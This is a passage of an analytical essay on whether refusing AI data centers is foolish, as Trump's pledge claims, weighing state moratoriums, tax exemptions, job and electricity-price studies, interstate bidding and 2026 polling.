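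It is unclear whether Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, will try to pause data center construction statewide or leave the decision to the towns. Mansoor includes her among the three winners who promised moratoriums but gives no terms, and the same sentence wrongly calls all three Republican opponents incumbents, when only Abbott was. PBS News more cautiously says all three winners took "hard-line stances." Acton was at least tougher on data centers than her opponent.

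Maine also elected a governor who wants a pause, Hannah Pingree. Ruddock wrote on November 5 that candidates in Kansas and Alaska who had called for moratoriums until their states passed regulations looked likely to win. None of these new governors had taken office by early December, so their promises had not yet stopped any projects.

### The states still courting data centers

Some states still want data centers. In 2025, West Virginia passed a law that bars counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to data centers the state certifies as "high impact". Louisiana's utility commission approved three new gas power plants in August 2025 to serve a huge Meta data center in Richland Parish, a poor rural area. In January 2026, Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced that Elon Musk's company xAI would spend more than $20 billion on a data center in Southaven. He called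 it the largest private investment in the state's history.

All three states have Republican governors, and none held an election for governor in 2026. They are the states most likely to accept Trump's offer. But a state's enthusiasm in 2025 is only moderate evidence of its position now. Abbott went from wanting an epicenter to ordering a moratorium in about nine months, and the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi are nearing the end of their terms, with elections due in 2027.

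Trump was right about "many" states if he meant only that many have not refused data centers. By early December 2026, New York and Texas had each imposed a statewide pause, and Georgia, Maine and probably Ohio had elected governors who wanted one. Adding Kansas and Alaska would bring the number to seven, leaving 43 states. More than 30 states offered data centers some kind of tax exemption in 2025.

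However, the count of 43 willing states makes the claim look stronger than it is, because much of the construction was planned for the reluctant states. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reports. Restrictions include much more than bans, and some of that capacity would never have been built anyway. Even so, without Texas, Georgia and Ohio, the willing states are much less useful to an AI company than their number suggests.

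The tally may also overstate support by treating a tax exemption as a sign that a state wants data centers. Many of these exemptions date from years when data centers were modest buildings that few people noticed. A legislature that has not repealed its exemption may support data centers, be divided over them, or be occupied with other matters. The number of states that want hyperscale data centers and have recently acted to attract them is probably well below 30.

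### When a state and a county disagree

The pledge treats each state as having one opinion. Two places show how much that leaves out.

Residents of Thomas and Davis, two small towns in Tucker County, West Virginia, have fought a planned data center and its gas power plant since 2025. West Virginia is about as willing as any state to host data centers. Its environmental agency gave the power plant an air permit in August 2025, and if the state certifies the data center as high impact, the 2025 law will leave local governments almost no power to block it. Trump could therefore work with the state to get a data center built despite the objections of people who would live beside it.

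Few states have gone as far as West Virginia, and in most of the others a willing governor would first need the legislature to pass a similar law. Legislators might hesitate to do so after the recall in Piqua. A state can sometimes build a data center itself without the town's approval. In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, residents are fighting a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal weapons laboratory. The university belongs to the state and is generally exempt from local zoning.

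Jay, Maine, wants a data center to replace the paper mill it lost in 2023. The moratorium would have stopped the project if Mills had not vetoed the bill. In most states, a town can refuse a data center on its own, but a company with a town's approval still needs state permits. Pingree, who replaces Mills in January, could sign a new moratorium with or without an exemption for Jay. A moratorium without an exemption would block a project the town wants, and Trump's pledge may not help Jay because he promised to work with states.

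## Whether hosting data centers makes a state rich

Jay hopes a data center will bring back some of the jobs and taxes it lost with its paper mill. Trump wrote on August 31 that communities that welcome data centers would get lower taxes and jobs "all over the place", according to Gioino's *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (2026).

Hosting data centers makes a state as a whole rich only if the investment is large, enough of it stays in the state, the jobs last, tax revenue rises, and other residents' costs don't cancel the gains. A state's economy can grow while its government loses money, and one county can profit from a data center while households elsewhere pay more for electricity.

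### The investment and where it goes

The five biggest builders of data centers will spend about $800 billion on them in 2026, equal to roughly 9% of American capital spending, according to Collyns's *Data Centers* (2026). In Virginia, operators reported investing $80.6 billion in the two fiscal years that ended in June 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

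Most of that money leaves the state almost at once. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of which buys computing equipment. Virginia does not make the chips, and no other state makes enough of them. That leaves about $2.7 billion for land, buildings and power infrastructure. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that electrical and mechanical systems make up 53% of construction costs. Local electricians may install the transformers, but these are usually made elsewhere.

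The same thing happens nationally. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had added about 0.3% to GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% counting the related rise in the stock market. Data center spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75% of what the extra spending buys is imported, which is about 1% of GDP.

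This estimate is a poor guide to how much any single state gains. The Fed's model treats the country as one economy, so it subtracts losses in one place from gains in another. For example, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which slows home building in states that have no data centers. A state with a lot of data center construction could therefore gain far more than 0.3%. But anything a state buys from other states counts as an import, so it keeps a smaller share of each project's spending than the country does. The stock market gains go to shareholders, very few of whom live in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

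### Jobs during construction and afterward

Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. Gioino reports that a $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 people at the height of construction and will keep about 300 once the servers are running. Construction work can last for years in a region that attracts one project after another, as Northern Virginia has, but it ends when new projects stop coming.

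Texas requires few permanent jobs in return for its tax exemption. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that a data center larger than 100,000 square feet qualifies with 20 jobs and $200 million of investment over five years, while one larger than 250,000 square feet needs 40 jobs and $500 million. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief tax official, requires the jobs to be in the same county as the data center and does not count jobs moved from another Texas county. At least four of the first 20 data centers that the comptroller's office audited had not created the jobs they promised.

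Measuring the wider effect on employment is difficult because developers choose places that are already growing. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright therefore compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it, using about 1,500 data centers, 52 canceled projects and county employment records from 2003 to 2024. Their Brookings study, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, reports that employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade after a large data center opened. Because few people worked in data processing to begin with, the increase amounts to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. Home prices rose by 2% to 5%, which helps owners but hurts renters.

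Alvarez and colleagues are more optimistic. They studied nearly all American counties from 1995 to 2020. To separate the effect of data centers from the reasons developers chose a county, they also had to predict where data centers would grow. They did this by combining the growth of data centers abroad with two traits each county had before the boom, its distance from long-haul fiber-optic cables and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. Then they checked whether counties with higher predicted growth did better.

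When a county's cumulative data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, total employment rose by 3.9% and residents' combined income by 8.2%. But when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment effect fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The effects on income and house prices remained significant.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Alvarez and colleagues found that total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9%, so the average worker was probably not earning more. The county had more workers, and its property owners were richer. The Alvarez data end in 2020, before the largest AI campuses existed, so a modern campus might have a different effect.

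The industry's figures are much higher. A study by the accounting firm PwC, funded by a data center trade group, found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 Texas jobs in 2024 and raised the state's GDP by $65.8 billion. That would be more than 300 jobs for each of the 335 data centers the Tribune counts as operating in Texas. A typical data center has fewer than 200 long-term jobs, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce figure that Gioino cites, so PwC's total probably includes construction workers or a broad range of related businesses.

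Totals like this often come from input-output models, which estimate how spending in one industry spreads to suppliers and to the shops where workers spend their pay. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the results as gross impacts, meaning they do not subtract jobs that would have existed anyway. The results also depend heavily on the multiplier, the number of jobs added elsewhere for each data center job. Virginia's model adds about 2.4, while a Washington State work group heard estimates of four to six, according to the Washington Department of Revenue (2025).

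A small town can still gain a lot. The same work group found that data centers had directly created about 900 jobs in Quincy, Washington, which has roughly 8,000 residents. That many jobs can make up a good part of a town's economy, though they would be a tiny share of employment in a state with millions of workers. Quincy has a cluster of data centers built over many years, so a town with a single campus would likely gain fewer jobs.

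### Counties collect and states exempt

The strongest argument for data centers is their effect on local budgets. A data center contains expensive property that a county can tax, and it employs few people who need roads or schools. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects about $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to Sowers's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026). That is about $3,000 per resident. The Washington work group expected continued construction to keep lowering property tax rates in the towns around Quincy that were getting new campuses.

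State governments usually depend on income and sales taxes. A data center has few employees to pay income tax, and its largest purchase is servers, which at least 38 states exempt from sales tax or subsidize in some other way, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026).

Virginia has the best data on how hosting data centers affects a state budget. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimated that the state's data center tax exemption cost $3.23 billion over the two fiscal years to June 2025. It expected the data centers and the jobs they support to generate $1.72 billion in state taxes and $3.63 billion in local taxes over five years. State and local governments together would collect $2.1 billion more than the exemption cost, but the state itself would recover only about half of that cost.

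In November 2026 the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reported that the exemption returned only 22 cents in state revenue for every dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The tax department's report showed a higher return, probably in part because it counts taxes from 7,785 existing data center jobs as well as new ones. Its model assumes that the existing jobs might disappear without the exemption.

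JLARC also found that each $1 million of exempted tax created 29 jobs and added $6 million to Virginia's economy (Scott 2026, *JLARC*). The state still lost money, recovering only 22 cents per dollar exempted, because it collected less than 4 cents in tax on each extra dollar of economic activity. The 29 jobs must be mostly in construction and other businesses, since data center operators reported adding less than one permanent job per $1 million exempted.

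Virginia lawmakers kept the exemption in 2026 but added a temporary tax on data centers' electricity use that could raise up to $1.2 billion, according to *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group that criticizes the exemption.

### The forecast for Texas

Texas lawmakers badly underestimated the cost of their exemption. When they created it in 2013, the official estimate was that it would cost $14.6 million over two years, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. The comptroller now projects a cost of $3.3 billion for the two-year budget period from September 2027 through August 2029. As recently as three years ago, the office expected a two-year cost of about $180 million, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April.

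People sometimes confuse the $3.3 billion with a separate, annual figure from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. The group's April 2025 report, LeRoy and Tarczynska's *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, found that ten states together were giving up about $3.1 billion a year, with Texas losing the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). At least 14 states did not disclose their losses, Fortune (2026) reports.

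The cost to Texas will probably be higher than $3.3 billion. The comptroller's chief revenue estimator told senators in July that the state had approved 59 more data centers this year and expected about ten more a month. He said the next estimate would be "significantly higher". Texas is also one of the few states that exempt the electricity data centers use, according to Warner and Thornton (2026), lawyers who summarized the hearing. The chair of the Senate Finance Committee plans a bill to reform or repeal the exemption in 2027.

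### A worked example with $1 billion of servers

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers for a data center in Texas. The state sales tax is 6.25%, so the exemption saves the company $62.5 million.

The campus in Lebanon, Indiana, gives an idea of how many jobs that purchase would bring. If two-thirds of the campus's $10 billion cost is computing equipment, $1 billion of servers would equip about 15% of it, which corresponds to 45 of its 300 permanent jobs. If those jobs were the state's only return, Texas would be paying about $1.4 million for each.

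But local governments would also collect property tax. Virginia's figures work out to about $66 million in local revenue, mostly from property taxes, and about $31 million in state revenue over five years for each $1 billion of exempt equipment. If a Texas project produced the same amounts, state and local governments would collect about $97 million in total, more than the exemption's $62.5 million cost.

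That comparison is misleading, because Texas loses the $62.5 million only if the company would have built there without the exemption. If the company would have gone to Oklahoma instead, Texas gave up nothing, since it would never have collected the tax. The result depends mostly on how much of the investment would have come anyway. The table shows the exemption's net gain or loss to Texas governments over five years for each $1 billion of servers.

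| Share that would have come anyway | State treasury | Local governments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$22 million | +$59 million | +$81 million |
| 50% | −$16 million | +$33 million | +$17 million |
| 100% | −$62.5 million | 0 | −$62.5 million |

In this example, the state treasury loses money if more than about a third of the investment would have come without the exemption. State and local governments combined lose money if that share is above about 61%. Local governments never lose money, which may help explain why many county officials like the exemption.

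The table probably overstates how well the state treasury does. Much of Virginia's state revenue comes from income tax, and Texas has no personal income tax. If the table used JLARC's 22 cents on the dollar instead, the treasury would start losing money at about 18%. Companies also replace their servers about every five years, and the largest Texas data centers can keep the exemption for up to 20 years, so the state could forgo the $62.5 million four times. But Texas gives less aid to school districts as their taxable property grows, so some of the local gain eventually reaches the state budget. Local governments would collect less if they offered their own tax breaks, which Virginia's figures leave out.

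Virginia's tax department assumes that only 10% of data center investment would come without the exemption, based on a 2019 JLARC estimate that 90% depended on it. Bahar and Wright's findings make that hard to believe for the largest data centers today. In counties with hyperscale data centers, state incentives equaled only about 2% of construction investment, and they conclude that companies choose these sites for power, land and fiber-optic cables. In counties with data centers that rent space to other companies, incentives equaled about 62% of investment. An exemption might change where those data centers get built, but they bring the fewest jobs.

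Washington State's tax exemption for data centers in three urban counties cost an estimated $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. Companies used it only to refurbish old data centers, not to build new ones, and an analyst for the legislature said they would likely have made those investments anyway, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). Companies reported adding nearly 300 temporary construction jobs and 53 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $800,000. The refurbished data centers did pay more property tax. Washington's governor now wants to end all such exemptions.

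A 2% difference may still decide between two otherwise equal sites, and a state that drops its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs could lose projects. The trade group for the big technology companies warned Texas senators that repeal could end the state's rise as a data center market. But this risk comes from competition between states. If all the states dropped their exemptions together, companies would still have to build most of these data centers somewhere, and the states would collect the tax.

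### How a data center changes other people's bills

Households pay for the electricity they use, the power plants kept available for hours of high demand, and the power lines. A data center can affect all three costs.

In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment usually sets the price for everyone. A new data center raises demand, so the grid operator uses costlier plants. The companies that sell power to households pay more for all of it and eventually pass on the increase. If the data center needs new high-voltage lines, the utility builds them and regulators let it charge customers for them. Texas divides those costs among groups of customers largely by how much power each group uses when summer demand peaks.

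But new demand can also lower bills. If a hypothetical network costs $100 million a year and delivers 1 billion kilowatt-hours, the average cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. When a data center buys another 500 million, the average falls to 8 cents if serving it adds $20 million in costs, but rises to 12 cents if it adds $80 million. The average rises only if the new power plants and wires cost more per kilowatt-hour than the old ones.

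Until recently, data centers seem to have lowered household electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity cut those prices by about 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. They used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where data centers would go, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and the plan should not affect today's electricity prices. All three work or have worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

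Alvarez and colleagues found the opposite, a small increase in electricity prices in counties with more data centers. Both results depend heavily on the method. The increase nearly vanished when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties within the same state, though that comparison could miss an increase that everyone in the state pays. The decrease shrank to almost nothing when Watten and colleagues used a simpler method that followed each state over time. Together, the results suggest that data centers had little effect on household prices before 2025.

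Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if supply cannot keep up, and that appears to have happened in the PJM region. According to Brookings, the annual cost of securing enough power supply there rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and data centers caused nearly two-thirds of the increase. The data centers' share is roughly $125 for each of the region's 65 million people, although businesses pay some of it. The people paying live across 13 states, and many of them are neither near a data center nor in a state that taxes one.

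Texas may see a similar increase. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), Zhou, Xia and colleagues modeled what would happen if developers finished all 371 data centers announced for the state by 2030, which could draw 38.9 gigawatts. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32%.

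Developers will almost certainly not finish all 371, but even a quarter of the planned demand produced 60% of the wholesale price increase in the model. The result ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather.

### Promises to pay

In response to worries about electricity bills, Trump wrote in December 2025 that AI companies would have more than enough electricity because they were building their own power plants, and that any excess would go to the public grid, Fox News reports. In March 2026, the White House also issued a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven major technology companies signed, according to Watten and colleagues.

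Companies do help households when they keep this kind of promise. When Zhou and colleagues assumed developers could build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase for households fell from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents. The data centers still needed the grid when a line failed, and Texas would still need an estimated $28 billion of transmission work, compared with $32 billion without the local plants.

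A data center that pays for its own connection and electricity can still raise the wholesale price that everyone else pays. In the Texas model, that increase was the larger part of the harm to other customers. To avoid it, companies have to add new supply about as fast as they add demand. Waits for gas turbines run up to seven years, so many companies may have to connect to the grid before their power plants are ready.

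Trump's statement that the companies build their own power plants was too broad when he made it. In Louisiana, the local utility is building the three gas plants for Meta's data center. Meta's contract with the utility runs for 15 years and gas plants usually last 30 or more, so other customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta leaves. PJM's failed plan to cut off large users that had not brought new power plants also suggests some were connecting without them.

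State regulation is a more reliable way to make companies pay than a pledge to the White House, because a utility can enforce its contracts. Ohio's minimum-payment rule, for example, protects other customers if a company builds less than it planned. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought similar commitments, such as minimum bills and long-term contracts. But these rules mainly cover the cost of wires and power plants and do little about the wholesale price of electricity.

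## Whether refusing is foolish: the arguments on each side

The only reason Trump gives in the pledge for calling a refusal foolish is the riches a state would lose. He had argued the point more fully on August 31, in a Truth Social post reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026). He wrote that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", that "plenty of other places" wanted them, and that China "could not be happier" about the movement against them.

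### From "backwards" communities to "foolish leadership"

Trump's August 31 post was harsher than most of what he had said that month. In an interview released on August 7, four days after Governor Greg Abbott held up new grid connections in Texas, Trump called Abbott's decision a mistake but added, "I'm not taking positions" (Goldenstein, *Trump calls Texas’ data center opposition a “mistake”*, 2026). He also told reporters in August that a Republican who opposed a data center was "OK with me".

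Several Republicans publicly disagreed with the post. Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee, who wanted more local control and suggested building on military bases, said "I guess I'm backwards and poor," according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*. Darren Bailey, the party's candidate for governor of Illinois, wrote that he and Trump "don't see eye to eye" and that data centers threatened farmland and raised costs. Doug Heye, a Republican strategist, thought Trump was right "despite the clumsiness with which he said it". Vice President JD Vance softened the message the same day. He blamed higher electricity bills for perhaps 99% of the backlash and said data centers should put power back into the grid.

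Abbott had given his answer before the August 31 post. On August 7 his spokesman defended the Texas pause by pointing out that fewer than 10% of data centers had responded to the state's requests for figures on power and water. On August 23 Abbott said on television that the companies had "dug their own grave" by moving into communities without winning support first, as Pantazi and Geman (2026) report in *Texas welcomed the AI boom*. His campaign did not respond when NOTUS asked about the post.

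By November 6, Trump was blaming "leadership" instead of communities, as he had once before. In July, after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits, he accused her of giving up "LIQUID GOLD" and named Texas among the states seeking the companies she had turned away, according to Griffing's *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (2026). Texas ordered its own pause within weeks. Trump may have gone back to blaming leaders because voters had just rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot, and insulting them again would have been awkward. He also dropped the argument about China, which left money as the pledge's only argument.

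### Refusals, pauses and conditions

A leader can refuse outright, pause, or accept with conditions, and the arguments for and against are different for each. An outright refusal, such as the bans that several Ohio towns adopted in November, has no end date. A pause stops projects while officials study them or write rules, as in New York. Conditional acceptance lets a developer build once it meets certain terms. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal of this kind from Nevada, under which data centers would pay for their electricity and leave the state's water supply intact. Local governments would also get help negotiating benefits agreements, which are contracts in which a developer promises nearby residents things such as payments or noise limits.

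Politicians' labels for their proposals can mislead. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed a moratorium that would exempt companies able to guarantee residents property tax relief, according to TechSpot. His moratorium therefore amounts to conditional acceptance. Stacy Garrity, the party's candidate in Pennsylvania, called for a pause with no end date, which is close to a refusal.

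Trump also sets conditions. He wrote in July that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power" and that any leftover should go to the state and the local community. It would be inconsistent for him to call a governor foolish for demanding the same thing, so his disagreement is with refusals and long pauses.

### The case that refusal is a mistake

If a county turns a data center away, the developer can often build in another county. The first county loses the tax revenue, and the country ends up with just as many data centers. A data center elsewhere on the same regional grid can still raise the first county's electricity prices, though the county does avoid the noise, traffic and water use.

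This argument was stronger when few places refused. Local objections blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch, reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. Some of the developers will find another site, but each refusal leaves them fewer places with enough land and power.

The China argument depends on refusals blocking enough data centers to slow American progress in AI, which might let China take the lead in a technology with military uses. Politicians in both parties worry about this. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said a national moratorium would be "China First" and agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would be like waving a "surrender flag", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. Jason Anavitarte,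 a Republican state senator in Georgia, wants leaders to listen to residents but also to consider the "technology arms race", Spotlight PA (2026) reports.

Trump used both arguments in the same post, but they are in tension. If plenty of other places want data centers, a single town's refusal doesn't help China. The arguments are consistent only if a few refusals are harmless but a great many would do damage. That seems plausible, but it means any one town contributes very little. A town that accepted a data center for national security would bear local burdens for a benefit spread across 340 million people, which is a reason for the federal government to pay the town.

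The size of the American lead also matters. Trump said in a mid-August interview that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). If he is right, the country can probably spend a year agreeing on terms without losing its lead. Heye would disagree, since he thinks "the next 50 years could rest on the next five regarding AI". And an American company that cannot build at home may build in a friendly country. The United States would then lose some control, but China would gain much less than the slogan implies.

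Some supporters of data centers also claim that China is behind the protests. According to Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers*, the investor Kevin O'Leary said so, then acknowledged he had no evidence, and two Utah groups have sued him for defamation. The social network X, which relies on large data centers for its AI, says it found a network of Chinese bots posting against data centers, though the votes in Ohio were cast by people.

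### What money leaves out

A state could sensibly refuse a data center even if it would gain money from it. A column in the Whitesboro News-Record, a small-town Texas newspaper, warns rural Texans against letting the state capital "turn this into a math problem about our power bills". The columnist argues that if cost is the only question, the companies have already won, because they can always "write a bigger check than your county will ever see".

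Neighbors of data centers worry about wells running low, cooling fans that hum all night, exhaust from generators and gas turbines, and the loss of farmland. Courier Texas' *Trump's stance on data centers at odds with most Texans* reports that researchers have raised possible mental health effects from low-frequency noise, though that evidence doesn't establish that the effects occur.

It is unclear how much these worries matter compared with bills. In a May poll of 1,000 people, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 58.8% would think about higher energy or water prices and 50.4% about environmental harm. Only about 27% would think about local jobs, and about the same share about tax revenue. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes polling that suggests many people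 care more about how a data center would change life in their community than about bills. Both findings could be true, since the worry that comes to mind first may not be the one that decides a person's view.

Supporters can fairly reply that developers know how to reduce most of these harms. Basu reports that the investor Gavin Baker thinks new projects should have to use closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water but often takes more electricity. Walls and distance reduce noise. The farmer who sells the land usually sells willingly, and the developer can pay the neighbors, who have no say in the sale. Refusing is still rational for someone who simply wants the town to stay as it is, since none of these measures would satisfy them.

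Others object to losing control over whether to host a data center. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, has a bill that would leave the choice to local communities. Critics usually reply that a few hundred neighbors could then block a project that would benefit a whole state, as often happens with housing. But local control would also protect towns that want a data center, such as Jay, Maine, from a statewide moratorium.

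### When states bid against each other

A state may also accept a data center on terms so generous that it gains very little. Suppose a company will build one data center in either of two states, East and West. Each state can accept the company's terms or insist on conditions, such as full sales tax and quieter cooling, that cost the company $30 million. After its own costs, the host state gains $70 million with the conditions and $40 million without them. The company picks the cheaper state, or chooses at random if the offers are equal. The table shows each state's average gain.

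| | West insists on conditions | West accepts the company's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **East insists on conditions** | $35 million each | East $0, West $40 million |
| **East accepts the company's terms** | East $40 million, West $0 | $20 million each |

Whatever West does, East gains more by accepting the company's terms. It gets $40 million instead of $35 million if West insists, and $20 million instead of nothing if West accepts. West is in the same position, so both accept and average $20 million, although they would have averaged $35 million if both had insisted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Either state could then add a tax break to win for certain, the other could match it, and so on until hosting was worth almost nothing.

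In this example, Trump would be right that outright refusal is foolish, since a state that refuses always gets zero. But it also shows why a governor might want other states to hold out for conditions too. They are less likely to do that if the president praises every state that says yes.

The example fails if the company strongly prefers one state. If East's cheap power is worth an extra $50 million to the company, East can impose its conditions and still win. Bahar and Wright's findings suggest that real hyperscale projects may often be like this. The example also fails if the company wants to build in both states, because then the states are not rivals. And if the company's terms would leave the host worse off than having no data center, neither state has a reason to accept them.

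An agreement between East and West also has limits. A third state could undercut them, or their conditions could be so strict that the company builds in neither state. In practice, several states are repealing or rewriting their tax exemptions without waiting for other states, according to TNW's *Trump says refusing a data centre is a mistake. Abbott disagrees*. A national minimum standard would prevent undercutting within the country. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 61% of voters wanted Congress to make the companies' voluntary pledge binding, and 15% thought the voluntary version was enough.

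### Whether holding out pays

A state that refuses now may get better terms later. Abbott's August order held up about 1,800 proposed data centers, according to NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*. Within about a week, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had promised to address concerns about their energy and water use, according to Weber's *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (2026). Most companies had ignored the state's earlier questions. But promises are easy to make, and with voters so hostile, the companies might have made them without the order.

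A pause gives a state bargaining power only if companies expect it to last and know how to end it. The Texas pause was weak on both counts. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle", and Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, warned that he could "change his mind November 4th", the day after the election, Courier Texas reports. According to TNW, Abbott wanted developers to win local support but had not defined what would count as approval.

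Waiting is also risky, because investors may lose interest in AI or developers may choose other sites while a legislature argues. A state with spare power can probably wait without losing much, since that power will still be valuable in two years. A state that can offer only cheap land and a tax break has less to bargain with.

### Leaders and their voters

A policy that is good for a state can still ruin the politician who adopts it. By the end of August, residents of more than a dozen cities and towns were trying to recall officials who had supported data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026). The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were "the anchor hanging around [Ohio Senator Jon] Husted's neck". Refusing does not reliably protect politicians either, since Abbott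 lost three months after ordering his pause.

Polls in 2026 found that most Americans opposed having a data center nearby. When Gallup (2026) asked from March 2 to 18 about building data centers "in your area to support artificial intelligence", 48% were strongly opposed, 23% were mildly opposed and 27% were in favor. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June, 57% opposed having one in their community and 14% were comfortable with it (Reuters, 2026). Asked whether building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, 33% agreed and 64% disagreed.

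A survey of 1,045 likely voters from November 15 to 17, after the pledge, found that 57% opposed a local data center and 35% supported one, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Opposition had been 52% in July. Support varies much more than opposition between these polls, probably because some make it easier to give a neutral answer.

In late August, 51% of Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good for it, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). Some people may want the country to have more data centers, just not near them, but that does not explain most of the opposition.

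Two Pew Research Center surveys show how opinion changed. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 8,512 adults surveyed from January 20 to 26. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares them with the answers of 10,548 adults surveyed from July 20 to August 9. Pew asked whether data centers were "mostly good or bad" for five things. In January it asked only people who had heard of data centers, about three-quarters of the public, and it published the percentages for that group separately (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the share who answered "mostly bad".

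| Mostly bad for | January, all adults | January, adults who had heard of data centers | August, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 53% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 16% | 21% |

Some of the large rise among all adults may have come from people hearing about data centers for the first time. If everyone had heard of them by August, that could explain nearly all of the change on the environment and energy costs. It could not explain the change on quality of life, where the August figure was nine points higher than the January figure for people who already knew about data centers. Views on jobs and taxes also became more negative, although more people saw benefits than harms in both in January.

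Trump could reply that the public is badly informed. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found in June that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers. But in Pew's January survey, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This gives little support to the idea that ignorance causes the opposition, though it doesn't prove that learning more turns people against data centers, because people who are already angry probably read more.

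The polls also don't show that voters want to refuse data centers outright. In June, 62% of 2,585 registered voters wanted local governments to be cautious about new data centers and 24% wanted them to encourage construction, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). In the Rainey Center's poll, 66% supported making developers sign benefits agreements before they build. A leader who insists on strict conditions may therefore be closer to public opinion than one who bans data centers or welcomes them all.

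### The campaign to change opinion

Trump conceded in August that AI companies could "use a little public relations help", which they were already paying for. Basu reports that an advocacy group called Build American AI planned to spend $50 million defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group is an ally of Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and was starting its own super PAC to back sympathetic candidates.

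The industry's supporters make a more careful argument than Trump does. Baker published a six-part case, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread. It covers water, taxes, construction jobs, power, the environment and struggling towns such as Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the property tax base. Baker relies on special electricity rates that make the companies pay for new power plants and wires, so he is defending accepting data centers only on certain conditions.

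The Rainey Center found that support rose by a net 31 points when pollsters told voters that modern data centers recycle their water. That is a large effect, but voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, and many will not believe a company's claims about water. By November the campaign had no visible success in Ohio's local votes, though opposition might have been stronger without it.

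### Refusing because of AI itself

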